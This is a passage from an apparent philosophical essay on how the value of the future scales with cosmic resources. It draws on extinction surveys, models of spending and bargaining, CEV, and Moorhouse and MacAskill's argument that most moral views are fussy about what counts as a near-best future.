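People also disagree about whether creating happy lives is good. Participants in Caviola and colleagues' experiments thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. But in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint. On a view like Tom's, the value of distant galaxies comes almost entirely from people who would otherwise never exist, so such lukewarm answers count against it.

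People can also oppose a larger future because they fear what it would contain. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites research in which people on average wanted about 100 happy lives for every unhappy one before they would create a new world. The article suggests that people might apply a similar standard to space colonisation, but says that studies should ask about this directly. If people do apply such a standard, someone might reject a galaxy of mostly happy lives because of the unhappy ones, even though she still values additional good lives.

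### How bad extinction would be

Questions about extinction bring in the long-term future more directly. Schubert and colleagues used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people rank them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers asked those people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who picks the second and third considers extinction uniquely bad.

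Some participants read only the three outcomes. Others also read a reminder that humanity could recover from the partial catastrophe and have a long future, but could not recover from extinction. Another group read that humanity, if it survived or recovered, would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression.

| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | No prompt | Reminder of the long term | Utopian future |
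|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | not tested | 77% |
| People whose main cause is reducing existential risk | 86% | not tested | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 participants, the American sample 855, the student sample 196 and the last group 71. A short reminder doubled the share among the public, so the unprompted answers are poor evidence of a considered view. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the immediate deaths, which are almost as numerous in the partial catastrophe. In support, they found that 44% of the British sample thought extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, and 47% when the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. The sterilisation result was weaker in the American sample, at 29%, and the difference there was not statistically significant.

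We can't count the 77% as supporters of a scope-sensitive view. Let *a* be the value of the future without a catastrophe, *b* the value of the future after a recovery, and 0 the value of extinction. Extinction is uniquely bad if *b* is greater than *a* − *b*, that is, if *b* is more than half of *a*. In the utopian version, humanity recovers to its original size and then flourishes for a very long time. Ruth and Tom would both say that *b* is nearly as large as *a*, so both would find extinction uniquely bad. The versions differ in how good the future is and how clearly the text mentions it, but none mentions a future with more people or more planets.

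*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 66% and 70% of people in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within about a century would be bad. Of 185 Americans asked about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when a separate sample of 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

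This ranking reflects both how much participants value the future and what they think money can achieve. Most thought society could reduce the risk, but the researchers did not ask by how much. Someone with Tom's values might prefer to fund hospitals if she thought extra spending on preventing extinction would accomplish almost nothing. She might also believe that the living have a stronger claim on public money than people who may never exist.

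One of Coleman and colleagues' experiments tested whether people appreciate the scale of extinction. All 1,000 participants said how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. Answering about the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, which suggests that many people had not fully registered how much larger the world is than a city. Even so, 9.5% is very high if priorities should follow the expected number of deaths. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so the threshold for extinction should be about 8,000 times lower. Someone who would give the city top priority only if everyone in it were certain to die should give extinction top priority at about 0.01%.

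Lower thresholds did not change how people wanted to divide resources between extinction and five current problems. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues gave half the participants a 10–15 minute course in expected-value reasoning, which did not change the division either. They suggest that such priorities may be relatively fixed, but say people may not have known how to apply the training to extinction. The experiments compared a city with the Earth's present population, so neither result shows that people have thought about the size of the future and decided that it matters little.

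### A survey that could separate the explanations

A better survey would use gambles over futures that differ only in size. It would tell respondents that everyone in each future is as happy and free as in common-sense utopia, that nobody suffers badly and that there are no other civilisations. It would also say that the futures differ only from the year 3000, and that everyone alive today has the same life in all of them. Losing the gamble should lead to a smaller good future, not extinction, because otherwise someone might refuse to gamble just to protect people alive today.

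Each question offers a sure thing and a gamble, and asks how likely a win would have to be before the respondent would hope for the gamble if chance alone decided the outcome. If *v* is her value function, the answer should be

[*v*(sure thing) − *v*(loss)] / [*v*(win) − *v*(loss)]

The table gives the predicted answers to four such questions. The predictions count 100 billion people alive at a time as one star system and use the curve *r*/(*r* + 0.05) for Ruth.

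| Sure thing | Win | Loss | Tom | Logarithmic view | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion people | 100 billion people | 100 million people | 0.9% | 1.3% | 16% |
| 10 billion people | 100 billion people | 100 million people | 10% | 14% | 69% |
| 10 star systems | 100 star systems | 1 star system | 9% | 43% | 91% |
| 10 star systems | everything reachable | 1 star system | almost 0% | 3.5% | 90% |

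The questions about smaller populations help identify people who ignore the numbers. Someone who answers 90% whatever the sizes looks just like Ruth on the two questions about star systems. But Ruth still cares a great deal about the difference between one billion people and ten billion, so her answer should rise from 16% to 69% on the questions about smaller populations.

Respondents should answer once, read an explanation and then answer again. The explanation could use pictures to convey the sizes, show people their own answers side by side, and present the best case for Ruth's view and for Tom's at equal length. Coleman and colleagues' experience with training suggests testing afterwards whether people can apply what they have read. A control group should read an unrelated text of the same length, since some people will change their answers just because they are asked twice. Another group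 should see the explanation before answering, in case people stick to their first answers to appear consistent.

If someone's answers are flat before the explanation and match Tom's or Ruth's predictions after it, she had probably failed to picture the numbers. If they match Ruth's both times, that is good evidence of a satiable value, as far as a short explanation can test it. Half the respondents could read that a thousand other civilisations are already flourishing, which would test whether the ceiling applies to the whole universe or only to humanity's contribution. The survey could also include a question about paying to save birds. If people answer the gambles like Tom but offer the same amount for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, generally satiable values can't explain their offers. Asking them to divide a fixed sum of someone else's money between the two projects would help show whether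 their own budgets had limited what they offered.

Finally, the survey needs a question without risk, similar to the one Schubert and colleagues asked about extinction. It should ask which is the bigger improvement, going from 10 star systems to 100 or from 100 to 1,000. For Tom, the second step is ten times as big an improvement as the first. On the logarithmic view the two are about equal, and for Ruth the first is about ten times as big as the second. If someone agrees with Tom here but still wants a 90% chance of winning before she would give up 10 star systems for a gamble on 100, she is cautious about risk rather than content with less.

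## Checking whether wealth and reflection would change the answer

Surveys record what people want on today's incomes and after a few minutes of thought. The people who decide how to use other galaxies may be in a very different position. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect them to be millions or even billions of times richer than we are and to have AI advisers that reason about ethics better than any human. Someone who sounds like Ruth today might act like Tom in those conditions. Or she might keep her values but end up with a much smaller share of the resources than people who think like Tom.

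### What people buy once they have enough

Suppose someone wants a comfortable life for herself and also wants as many happy people as possible to exist. She has a budget *W*, spends *x* of it on herself and spends the remainder, *y*, on creating happy lives. Her utility is

*a*·ln(*x*) + *b*·*y*

An extra dollar spent on herself adds *a*/*x*, which shrinks as *x* grows, while an extra dollar spent on happy lives always adds *b*. She therefore spends everything on herself until *x* reaches *a*/*b*, where the two amounts are equal, and then spends every further dollar on happy lives.

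If *a*/*b* is $10 million, she spends nothing on happy lives with a budget of $5 million, half of a $20 million budget and 99.9% of a $10 billion budget. Weakening the wish raises the threshold but doesn't remove it. If she cared a thousand times less about happy lives, *a*/*b* would be $10 billion, so a $10 billion budget would leave nothing for them, but she would still spend 99.9% of $10 trillion on them. (The $10 million that would have satisfied most people in most of Bain and Bongiorno's countries isn't necessarily their *a*/*b*, which also depends on what else they would do with the money.)

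The result doesn't depend on the logarithm. In an example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, people with $10,000 each get √*x* units of utility from spending *x* dollars on basic needs, and 0.025 units from each dollar spent on simulated copies of themselves. The marginal return on basic needs, 1/(2√*x*), falls to 0.025 at $400, so they spend the other $9,600 on copies. The second wish doesn't have to be linear either. If its value were *b*·√*y* and the value of spending on oneself were still logarithmic, spending on oneself would grow only in proportion to √*y*, so its share of the budget would shrink towards zero.

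The result depends on returns diminishing faster for one wish than for the other. If both are logarithmic, with utility *a*·ln(*x*) + *b*·ln(*y*), the second wish gets a share of *b*/(*a* + *b*) at any level of wealth. Forethought suggests that fixed shares fit how people behave now, since they rarely give much more of their income after learning that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had thought.

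Fixed shares can also come from a bargain between two parts of one person, one that cares only about her own life and one that cares only about happy strangers. In Nash bargaining, they choose the split of her wealth that maximises the product of their gains. If both gains grow with spending in the same way, each part gets a constant share. If one gain is logarithmic and the other linear, the linear part's share grows with wealth, but much more slowly than it would if she maximised the sum of the gains.

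| Budget | Linear wish's share, wishes added up | Linear wish's share, logarithmic and linear parts bargain | Linear wish's share, fixed at half |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0% | 51% | 50% |
| $20 million | 50% | 57% | 50% |
| $10 billion | 99.9% | 84% | 50% |
| $100 trillion | almost 100% | 93% | 50% |

(In the bargaining column, the satiable part gains ln(1 + *x*/$10 million) and the linear part gains *y*.) Two people who both split $20 million evenly could therefore use a galaxy in very different ways, and we can't tell them apart by their present spending.

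Someone could also spend resources as Tom would but avoid gambles as Ruth would. Suppose 95% of her values are satiable and a happy solar system fulfils them, while fulfilment of the other 5% rises in proportion to resources. If she owned everything within reach, she would devote every other star system to that 5%, because nothing else she wants requires them. But the solar system alone would still score 95%, so she would refuse to risk it for the rest if the chance of extinction were above 5%. An AI acting for her should use distant galaxies once it has them, but accept very little danger to get them.

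### What billionaires' giving can show

Billionaires are the closest thing to a natural test. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill put billionaires' total wealth at around $16 trillion. At an assumed real return of 5%, that wealth would yield $800 billion a year without reducing the principal. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of that income. In Forethought's summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill adds that billionaires give barely a greater fraction of their wealth than the middle class.

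If *a*/*b* were typically $10 million and the linear wish were charitable, someone with $1 billion would give 99% of it to charity. Billionaires as a group clearly don't give that much, at least not yet. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude only that the figure "weakly suggests" that much greater wealth won't significantly raise the altruistic share.

This evidence is weak because several different kinds of people could produce the same 6%. Billionaires might have fixed-share preferences, or they might have a high threshold. Someone who gives 6% of a $1 billion budget could have an *a*/*b* of $940 million, in which case she would give 91% of $10 billion. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to follow the same people as their fortunes grew, since an average across all billionaires in one year mixes people who give nearly everything with people who give nothing.

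A donor who reinvests at 5% for 30 years will have 4.3 times as much to give, but until then she counts as giving nothing. The estimate also doesn't show where the other 94% goes, and much of it may be reinvested rather than spent. A donation isn't always evidence of a scope-sensitive value, since someone who restores the concert hall in her home town may have no interest in restoring a second one. Billionaires may also be a poor guide to what ordinary people would do with a galaxy, because they are an unusual group, many of whom worked hard to become rich.

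### Linear wishes that benefit nobody else

Selfish wishes, as well as altruistic ones, could absorb the surplus. Forethought's essay gives examples that could grow in proportion to resources. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000. He might also want to collect galaxies just to own them, to have ever more shrines to himself, or to have more galaxy-sized art installations than his rival.

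These wishes differ in how much of the cosmos they would use. Every copy of a person needs its own hardware, so a wish for copies has no natural stopping point. A longer life takes little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so less than one part in 10²⁴ of the Sun's output could sustain one person for as long as the Sun shines. Someone who wanted a longer life would have a use for the energy of other galaxies only if they hoped to outlast the stars. Rivalry is the most wasteful, because doubling both rivals' resources leaves neither better off, yet neither has a reason to stop building.

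Someone with two linear wishes will spend her whole surplus on one of them. If a dollar spent on copies of herself adds more than a dollar spent on happy strangers, this remains true however many copies she already has. In Forethought's main example, people value copies of themselves a thousand times as much as something everyone values, such as new civilisations of happy people. Each person, acting alone with a whole galaxy, spends all of it on copies. They could do better by making an agreement, which the section on gains among linear values covers. So even if great wealth makes nearly everyone spend like Tom, it might do nothing to bring about the people Tom hopes will exist.

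### Whether reflection would make values more scope-sensitive

There are decent reasons to expect reflection to move people towards Tom's view. Some people sound satiable only because they fail to picture how large the numbers are, which a patient adviser could correct. Most people are also unfamiliar with the arguments for linear views, such as that they let you value one region without knowing what is happening in others. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it plausible that reflection with the help of superintelligent AI would make people much more likely to adopt linear views that don't discount the future. But a good adviser would also explain fanaticism and the St Petersburg game, which push people towards a ceiling on value. Nobody knows which arguments would persuade someone who had studied both sides for years.

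Even if years of reflection would change her mind, she may not want to act on the result. Forethought's essay gives the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. You might suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests any special importance, but few people would cancel the present for that reason. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would dismiss the idea of reflecting on the good as confused, expect their views to survive it, or find their idealised self undesirably alien.

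Others would accept advice only within limits. Politicians choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to act on it. An environmentalist could likewise ask an AI how best to protect nature without asking whether nature matters as much as she thinks. The reflective self could try to explain its reasons, but an argument that would convince someone with a much better mind and a million years of thought may not convince her now. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

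Suppose Ruth's adviser reports that, after a million years of thought, she would want to fill the galaxies with something she can't currently understand. If there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, she can ask whether her future self is better at finding them. If there aren't, she has nothing outside herself to check the report against and must decide how much authority to give that future self. The report may also depend on the order in which she considered things. If reading one book before another would have led her to a different conclusion, there are several possible future selves, and she can't decide which one to follow just by gathering more information.

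The same applies between people. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. With a one-degree difference, the gap grows from 17 centimetres to 2.8 kilometres. They think humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so people may agree today only because they haven't reflected enough to diverge. People will also be able to alter their own minds and choose differently trained AI advisers, which gives them more ways to diverge.

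The comparison assumes that nothing makes the walkers converge. But some arguments may be strong enough to persuade almost anyone, or having a good experience may incline people to believe that it is good. Moorhouse and MacAskill take these possibilities seriously, but they don't expect most people to both reach the correct view and be motivated by it. MacAskill says that his reflective preferences are much more likely to be strong and cosmic in scale if humans, aliens and AIs broadly converge than if almost nobody does.

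People could also agree on how value grows with resources and still disagree about what to use those resources for. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who hold that value is proportional to total happiness, but disagree about which physical structures produce happiness most efficiently and which experiences are best. Each might then regard the other's galaxies as almost entirely wasted. If reflection made most people's values linear in this way, they could end up further apart than Ruth and Tom are now, since Ruth has no objection to what Tom does ten billion light years away.

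### What CEV would do with the result

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) asks what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Its rules for unclear results distinguish spread, muddle and distance. Spread means that the extrapolation is unpredictable, so a person might end up wanting any of several things. Muddle means that a person's wishes contradict each other. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to their present self. The distance is small if a short explanation would bring Ruth to share Tom's values, and large if her extrapolated self wants something she finds incomprehensible.

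These problems weaken the case for making something happen much more than the case for preventing something. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% probability that our distant future selves will value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we can't understand. This may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. By the same reasoning, an AI that expected humanity to become scope-sensitive for obscure reasons would protect the galaxies from destruction without rushing to fill them. Filling them all with one kind of experience would also steer humanity into a very narrow future, and that requires more agreement than ruling out a narrow future.

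Even if most people were like Ruth, they wouldn't necessarily decide what happens to the galaxies. Yudkowsky says that a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. Suppose extrapolation leaves 90% of people like Ruth and 10% like Tom, and the 10% agree on what to build. The AI might then build it in distant galaxies, since the rest have little reason to object. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, argues similarly that a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals should be able to prevent it, because hardly anyone would gain much from it once superintelligence exists. Tom's case is weaker than that group's, because he wants the AI to build something rather than just prevent something.

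If the people with linear wishes disagree about what to build, their wishes count against each other. Arbital says that the AI should leave such matters alone. For example, if people agree that they don't want a runaway AI to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI they build should prevent the first and not interfere with the second. The use of distant galaxies might then be left alone too, like the toppings. That would suit Ruth, but Tom loses almost everything if the galaxies stay empty, and if the AI lets people settle them freely, the fastest settlers will decide what fills them.

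CEV could also give less weight to selfish wishes than rich people's spending would. Yudkowsky wants it to include only the desires that people would want it to include. Someone who is ashamed of wanting shrines to himself might leave that desire out of his extrapolated volition, but still build the shrines if he owned a galaxy. This filter removes only wishes that people disown, so it would not remove the desire to own many galaxies from someone who is proud of it.

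Where humanity's course is still unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants the AI to keep options open and wait. On Ord's figures, Tom would lose only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies for each million years of waiting. Some philosophers have proposed such a "long reflection" before humanity uses the universe's resources. *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) collects their suggested durations, which range from centuries to millions of years. Hanson, an economist, strongly opposes the idea. A more serious problem than the lost galaxies is that somebody would have to stop everyone else from settling space in the meantime, and whoever had that power could impose their own values.

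### Who ends up holding the resources

People who share Tom's values could come to control most of the cosmos even if nobody changed their mind. In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson argues that competition will keep favouring families, firms and cultures that plan further ahead, until those that care about the distant future dominate. He thinks this would be very good, because neglect of the long run is arguably the world's biggest problem today.

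Saving is the simplest way this could happen. Suppose patient people own 1% of all wealth, earn 5% a year and reinvest everything. Everyone else earns the same return but spends most of it, so their wealth grows by 1% a year. After 200 years, the patient group owns 96% of all wealth. In practice, their saving would eventually push returns down and slow this growth. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that impartial altruists have a particular reason to save, since they can help more people later, and that they might choose to have more children.

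The evidence so far doesn't fit this story very well. If large groups were already saving for the distant future, returns on investment should have fallen towards the rate of economic growth. Hanson acknowledges in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* that returns have long stayed well above it. He suggests this could be because genes still control how much people discount the future, because humans are terrible at long-term plans, or because cultures haven't yet learned whom to trust with them. He leans towards the last explanation, which would allow patience to spread once someone solves that trust problem.

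The genetic explanation is less encouraging. A child carries half of each parent's genes, so natural selection favours parents who value a benefit to a child one generation later about half as much as the same benefit to themselves now. *Evolution of time preference by natural selection* (1994) uses this kind of reasoning to derive a long-term interest rate of ln(2) per generation, or about 2% a year. A reader of Hanson's post replied that ageing matters more, because people have little reason to save for a self who will be old or dead. If that is right, much longer lives might make people more patient, but Hanson doubts it because immortals could also prioritise the short run.

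Patience is also different from scope sensitivity. A patient person with Ruth's values stops saving once she has secured Earth's future, while one with Tom's values never has enough. Saving therefore favours people whose wishes have no saturation point, whether they want happy strangers or shrines.

Differences in attitudes to risk could work much faster. Forethought's article on moral public goods suggests that people with diminishing returns would trade away most of their resources, because they prefer guaranteed resources near Earth to distant ones that aliens might already occupy. Suppose Ruth owns only a claim to a distant galaxy of 100 billion star systems, with a 50% chance that it is already occupied. On her curve, *r*/(*r* + 0.05), the claim scores 50% and a single nearby star system scores 95%. To Tom, the claim is worth 50 billion star systems on average, so he will gladly give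 her a nearby one for it. Trades like this would leave people like Tom with nearly everything.

Repeated gambles can have the opposite effect. Suppose Tom can take a bet that doubles his stake 60% of the time and loses it 40% of the time. He stakes everything in every round because this raises his expected wealth by 20%. After ten rounds, he has a 0.6% chance of owning 1,024 times what he started with and a 99.4% chance of owning nothing. Among ten thousand such people with independent luck, about 60 would still have money, and together they would own about six times the group's original wealth. If they had all bet on the same event, they would almost certainly all be ruined. Over enough rounds, the same would happen even with independent luck. Risk-taking therefore spreads linear values only when the gambles are few and largely independent, which may be true of claims to separate galaxies.

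Early lock-in could stop the slower of these processes. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that patient values won't have time to become dominant if people make the most important decisions soon and those decisions persist. In the savings example, the patient group would own only about 2% if an agreement fixed everyone's share after 20 years, and 33% after a century. Trade in risky claims could happen right away. If the agreement assigned ownership but let people trade, Ruth could swap her galaxy for a nearby star the next day.

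## Judging how close a future comes to the best one

Moral views differ in how much they require of a future, so we can't judge how good the result will be just from knowing who will own the galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view easygoing if, by its standards, many likely futures are mostly great (at least half as good as the best feasible one), and fussy if very few are, say less than 1%. In *No Easy Eutopia* they argue that most plausible views are fussy, including many that set an upper limit on value.

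The likely futures in this definition are those in which humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. Fussiness is therefore about how narrow a range of futures comes close to the best. Even a narrow range can be easy to reach if people try to reach it.

### What linear views require

On a linear view, a future is mostly great only if people use nearly all the resources within reach, and use them in nearly the best way. Its score is the share of resources in use multiplied by their average efficiency, which is the value they produce per unit compared with the best possible use. Strictly, the score only has to reach 0.5. Filling half the reachable galaxies with the best possible thing would just reach that, but using 70% of them at 70% efficiency would fall slightly short, at 0.49.

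The first condition rules out common-sense utopia, as Tom's scores showed, but not a civilisation that spreads everywhere, which Moorhouse and MacAskill consider feasible and even likely. How close such a civilisation comes to the best future depends on the second condition.

Since a linear view values each region independently, some arrangement of matter must produce the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. It might be a planet that flourishes for an epoch, or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most other uses of the same resources would produce far less value, because value per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed. In a fat-tailed distribution, a few extreme cases account for much of the total, as when the richest people hold much of a society's wealth.

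They note that city sizes, scientific citations and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes also follow this pattern. For experiences, they quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky, who thought a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy could be worth ten years of life. They suspect both men exaggerated. They also cite a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

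Taken literally, the survey result would imply an astonishingly fat tail. In a Pareto distribution, the standard model of a fat tail, the largest value in a sample is at least twice the second largest with probability 2^(−α), where a smaller α means a fatter tail. If this happens more than half the time, α is below 1 and the distribution has no finite average. More likely, people have no unit for intensity and say "twice" when they mean "clearly more".

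In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi also consider evidence against fat tails. The perceived strength of light and sound grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are signs that the strength of pleasant feelings does too. But this pattern might hold only within one kind of experience. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while both are vastly better than eating ice cream.

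MacAskill and Assadi also suggest a test: choose between ten years that are always as good as the best moments of your life, and three days of the best experience any being could have, followed by almost ten years of neutral experience. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so anyone who prefers the ten years apparently doesn't think the best possible experience is more than 1,200 times better than the best human ones. MacAskill and Assadi find the ten years better, or at least not clearly worse. They caution that we may lack the imagination to judge this, and that we did not evolve to be as happy as possible, so other minds might reach much higher peaks.

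The best uses could also be far better than most *possible* uses without being far better than the *likely* ones. Almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, for example, but General Motors is still likely to produce one. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about a strong version of the fat-tail claim, namely that the very best uses are on average over a thousand times as valuable as the other uses with positive value.

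A linear view can be fussy without a fat tail, because fussiness requires a much smaller gap in efficiency. If people fill every galaxy with things a third as efficient as the best, the future scores 33% and is not mostly great. A fat tail would determine how far such a future falls short.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even uncertainty about the tail is enough, because averaging over the possibilities gives a fat-tailed expectation. The result depends on what we hold fixed when we average. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the best use is 10 times as good as a typical one, a 9% chance that it is 1,000 times as good, a 0.9% chance that it is 100,000 times as good, and so on. These possibilities add 9, 90, 900 and increasingly large amounts to the expected ratio, so it is infinite. MacAskill and Assadi treat this kind of result as a sign that the method gives too much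 weight to extreme hypotheses. If we instead fix the value of the best use at 1, a typical use is worth about 0.09 on average, and nearly all of that comes from the first hypothesis.

### How one mistake could cost most of the value

People could also fill the universe with the wrong things without noticing. Suppose the same energy can support either a hundred billion lives with a welfare of 10 each or a trillion lives with a welfare of 2 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, the second population is worth twice as much as the first. On a critical-level view, which adds up only the amount by which each life's welfare exceeds a threshold and subtracts any shortfall, the result is reversed. With a threshold of 3, the first population is worth 700 billion and the second is worth minus one trillion. Whichever population a civilisation chooses, at least half of the achievable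 value is lost on one of these views, even though everyone alive may be content.

Digital minds create a similar problem. If people own them as they own software today, those minds may live much worse lives than they could have. If they have full voting rights and multiply quickly, they could soon outvote humans on everything, which would be a disaster on views that give special importance to human values. A galaxy of blissful machines without friendship or knowledge might be close to ideal if only conscious experience matters, but nearly worthless if wellbeing also requires those things. In choices like these, often no option is safe on every reasonable view. Moorhouse and MacAskill list many more, including how much suffering to tolerate for the sake of freedom and whether a future of near-identical lives loses something.

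They support this with past and present examples. Many past societies practised slavery and subjugated women, and most people saw nothing wrong with either. Today environmentalists, socialists and opponents of abortion can each find a moral catastrophe in the world. But some present evils, such as children dying of preventable diseases, result partly from poverty and might disappear in a rich enough world. The examples about population and digital minds are stronger evidence because wealth alone wouldn't settle the questions they raise.

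To show how such mistakes combine, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of a future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the mean value with *n* factors is (1/2)ⁿ. With five factors, the mean is 1/32, or about 0.03, and a future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034. In a six-factor example, a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. These scores average 0.78, but their product is 0.02 because one of them is so low.

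The best feasible future is defined as one at the 99.99th percentile. With five factors, such a future has a product of 0.64. Dividing each product by 0.64 gives its share of the best feasible future, so a mostly-great future needs a product of at least 0.32. The table shows the results after this adjustment.

| Number of factors | Average future, as a share of the best feasible one | Share of futures that are mostly great |
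|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 16% |
| 3 | 14% | 4% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.08% |

Five factors are therefore enough to make a view fussy by the 1% standard, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each factor fell between 0.8 and 1 instead, about 95% of futures would be mostly great. If all five factors rose and fell together, the mean product would be 0.17 rather than 0.03, and 13% of futures would be mostly great. Some correlation seems likely, since a society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about wellbeing too. If value were the average of the five factors rather than their product, roughly 60% of futures would be mostly great.

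Some factors plausibly multiply, such as population size and quality of life, because a vast population is worth nothing if its lives are worth nothing. It is less clear that diversity works this way. Moorhouse and MacAskill say a future of happy and free clones could fall far short of ideal, but someone could regret the sameness and still think the happiness is worth a great deal.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a blog post, objects that the model's factors can't fall below zero. A civilisation could spread suffering wildlife across the universe or punish wrongdoers excessively, and the result might be worse than extinction. This gap in the model matters for anyone who wants to give humanity more power over the future. However, letting the factors go negative would not make mostly-great futures more common.

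The post also argues that with hundreds of factors, the average future would be so far below the best that improving the future would be astronomically more important than ensuring survival. This doesn't follow if we can fix only one factor at a time. However many factors there are, raising one from an average of 0.5 to a guaranteed 1 doubles the expected value, while raising the chance of survival from 80% to 100% increases it by a quarter, so the first gain is four times the second.

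### Adding up the good and the bad

Bounded views can be fussy for a different reason. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, these views may behave like linear ones, with the exceptions already described. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore consider a view with a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes. That view is satiable for good things, but whether it is easygoing depends on how it treats bad things.

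Let *g* be the amount of good and *b* the amount of bad, both measured in star systems, so that one unit of bad exactly offsets one flourishing star system on a linear view. With the curve *f*(*r*) = *r*/(*r* + 1), there are two ways to combine them:

- Separate aggregation applies the curve to each and then subtracts: *f*(*g*) − *f*(*b*).
- Joint aggregation subtracts first and then applies the curve: *f*(*g* − *b*).

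Separate and joint aggregation can rank the same options differently. Suppose humanity can create either ten units of good and one of bad, or five units of good and no bad. The second option scores 5/6, or 0.83, on both methods. The first scores 10/11 − 1/2, or 0.41, on separate aggregation and 9/10 on joint aggregation, which subtracts the bad from the good before scoring. Someone who aggregates separately will therefore choose the second option, while someone who aggregates jointly will choose the first.

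The disagreement is enormous at cosmic scale. The table describes a future in which humanity fills everything within reach and all of it is good except for the amount shown. The middle column shows the result if bad things can lower the score without limit, with each unit subtracting a full point.

| Amount of bad | Separate | Separate, no limit on bad | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a star system | 0.91 | 0.9 | almost 1 |
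| One star system | 0.5 | 0 | almost 1 |
| Ten star systems | 0.09 | −9 | almost 1 |
| The Milky Way | almost 0 | −100 billion | almost 1 |

One star system is a tiny fraction of the 2 × 10²¹ within reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare it to the same fraction of the world's wealth, which they put at $400 trillion, and which would come to about a fifty-thousandth of a cent. If one person in a billion had a life as bad as everyone else's is good, a civilisation that filled every reachable star system would contain 20 galaxies' worth of bad. If goods and bads are aggregated separately, such a future scores almost nothing.

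This happens because the first units count the most. By the time humanity has filled the universe, additional good adds almost nothing, but the first bad star system still subtracts half a point. A lower ceiling makes the problem worse. On Ruth's curve, *r*/(*r* + 0.05), one bad star system removes 95% of the achievable value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that on separate aggregation a mostly-great future must contain essentially nothing bad, but this is true only if the civilisation is huge. If a civilisation spans *r* star systems and a fraction *e* of what it creates is bad, its score is close to *r*/(*r* + 1) − *er*/(*er* + 1), which peaks at about 1/√*e* star systems. With one bad life in a billion, the ideal size is about 32,000 star systems, with a score above 0.999, and any size between roughly one star system and a billion scores about 0.5 or more. Someone who aggregates separately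 could therefore be quite easygoing about futures that stay small, but would have a strong reason to oppose settling other galaxies. The argument for fussiness depends on the further premise that humanity will expand that far.

Joint aggregation avoids this extreme sensitivity, but it has a problem that Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale-tipping. If a future contains a million galaxies of good and a million galaxies of bad that exactly offset each other, the net amount is 0 and the future is no better than extinction. Adding one flourishing star system raises its score to 0.5, and adding 99 instead raises it to 0.99. It seems absurd that such a tiny addition to two million galaxies could turn a worthless future into a nearly perfect one.

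Joint aggregation also gives strange results far from the balance point, so the problem remains even if, as a defender might answer, such an exact balance would almost never occur. A universe that is 60% good and 40% bad has a huge net amount of good, so it scores almost 1. But someone who finds common-sense utopia nearly ideal because everyone in it is happy would hardly say the same about a future with 8 billion galaxies of misery.

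### Ceilings, floors and extinction

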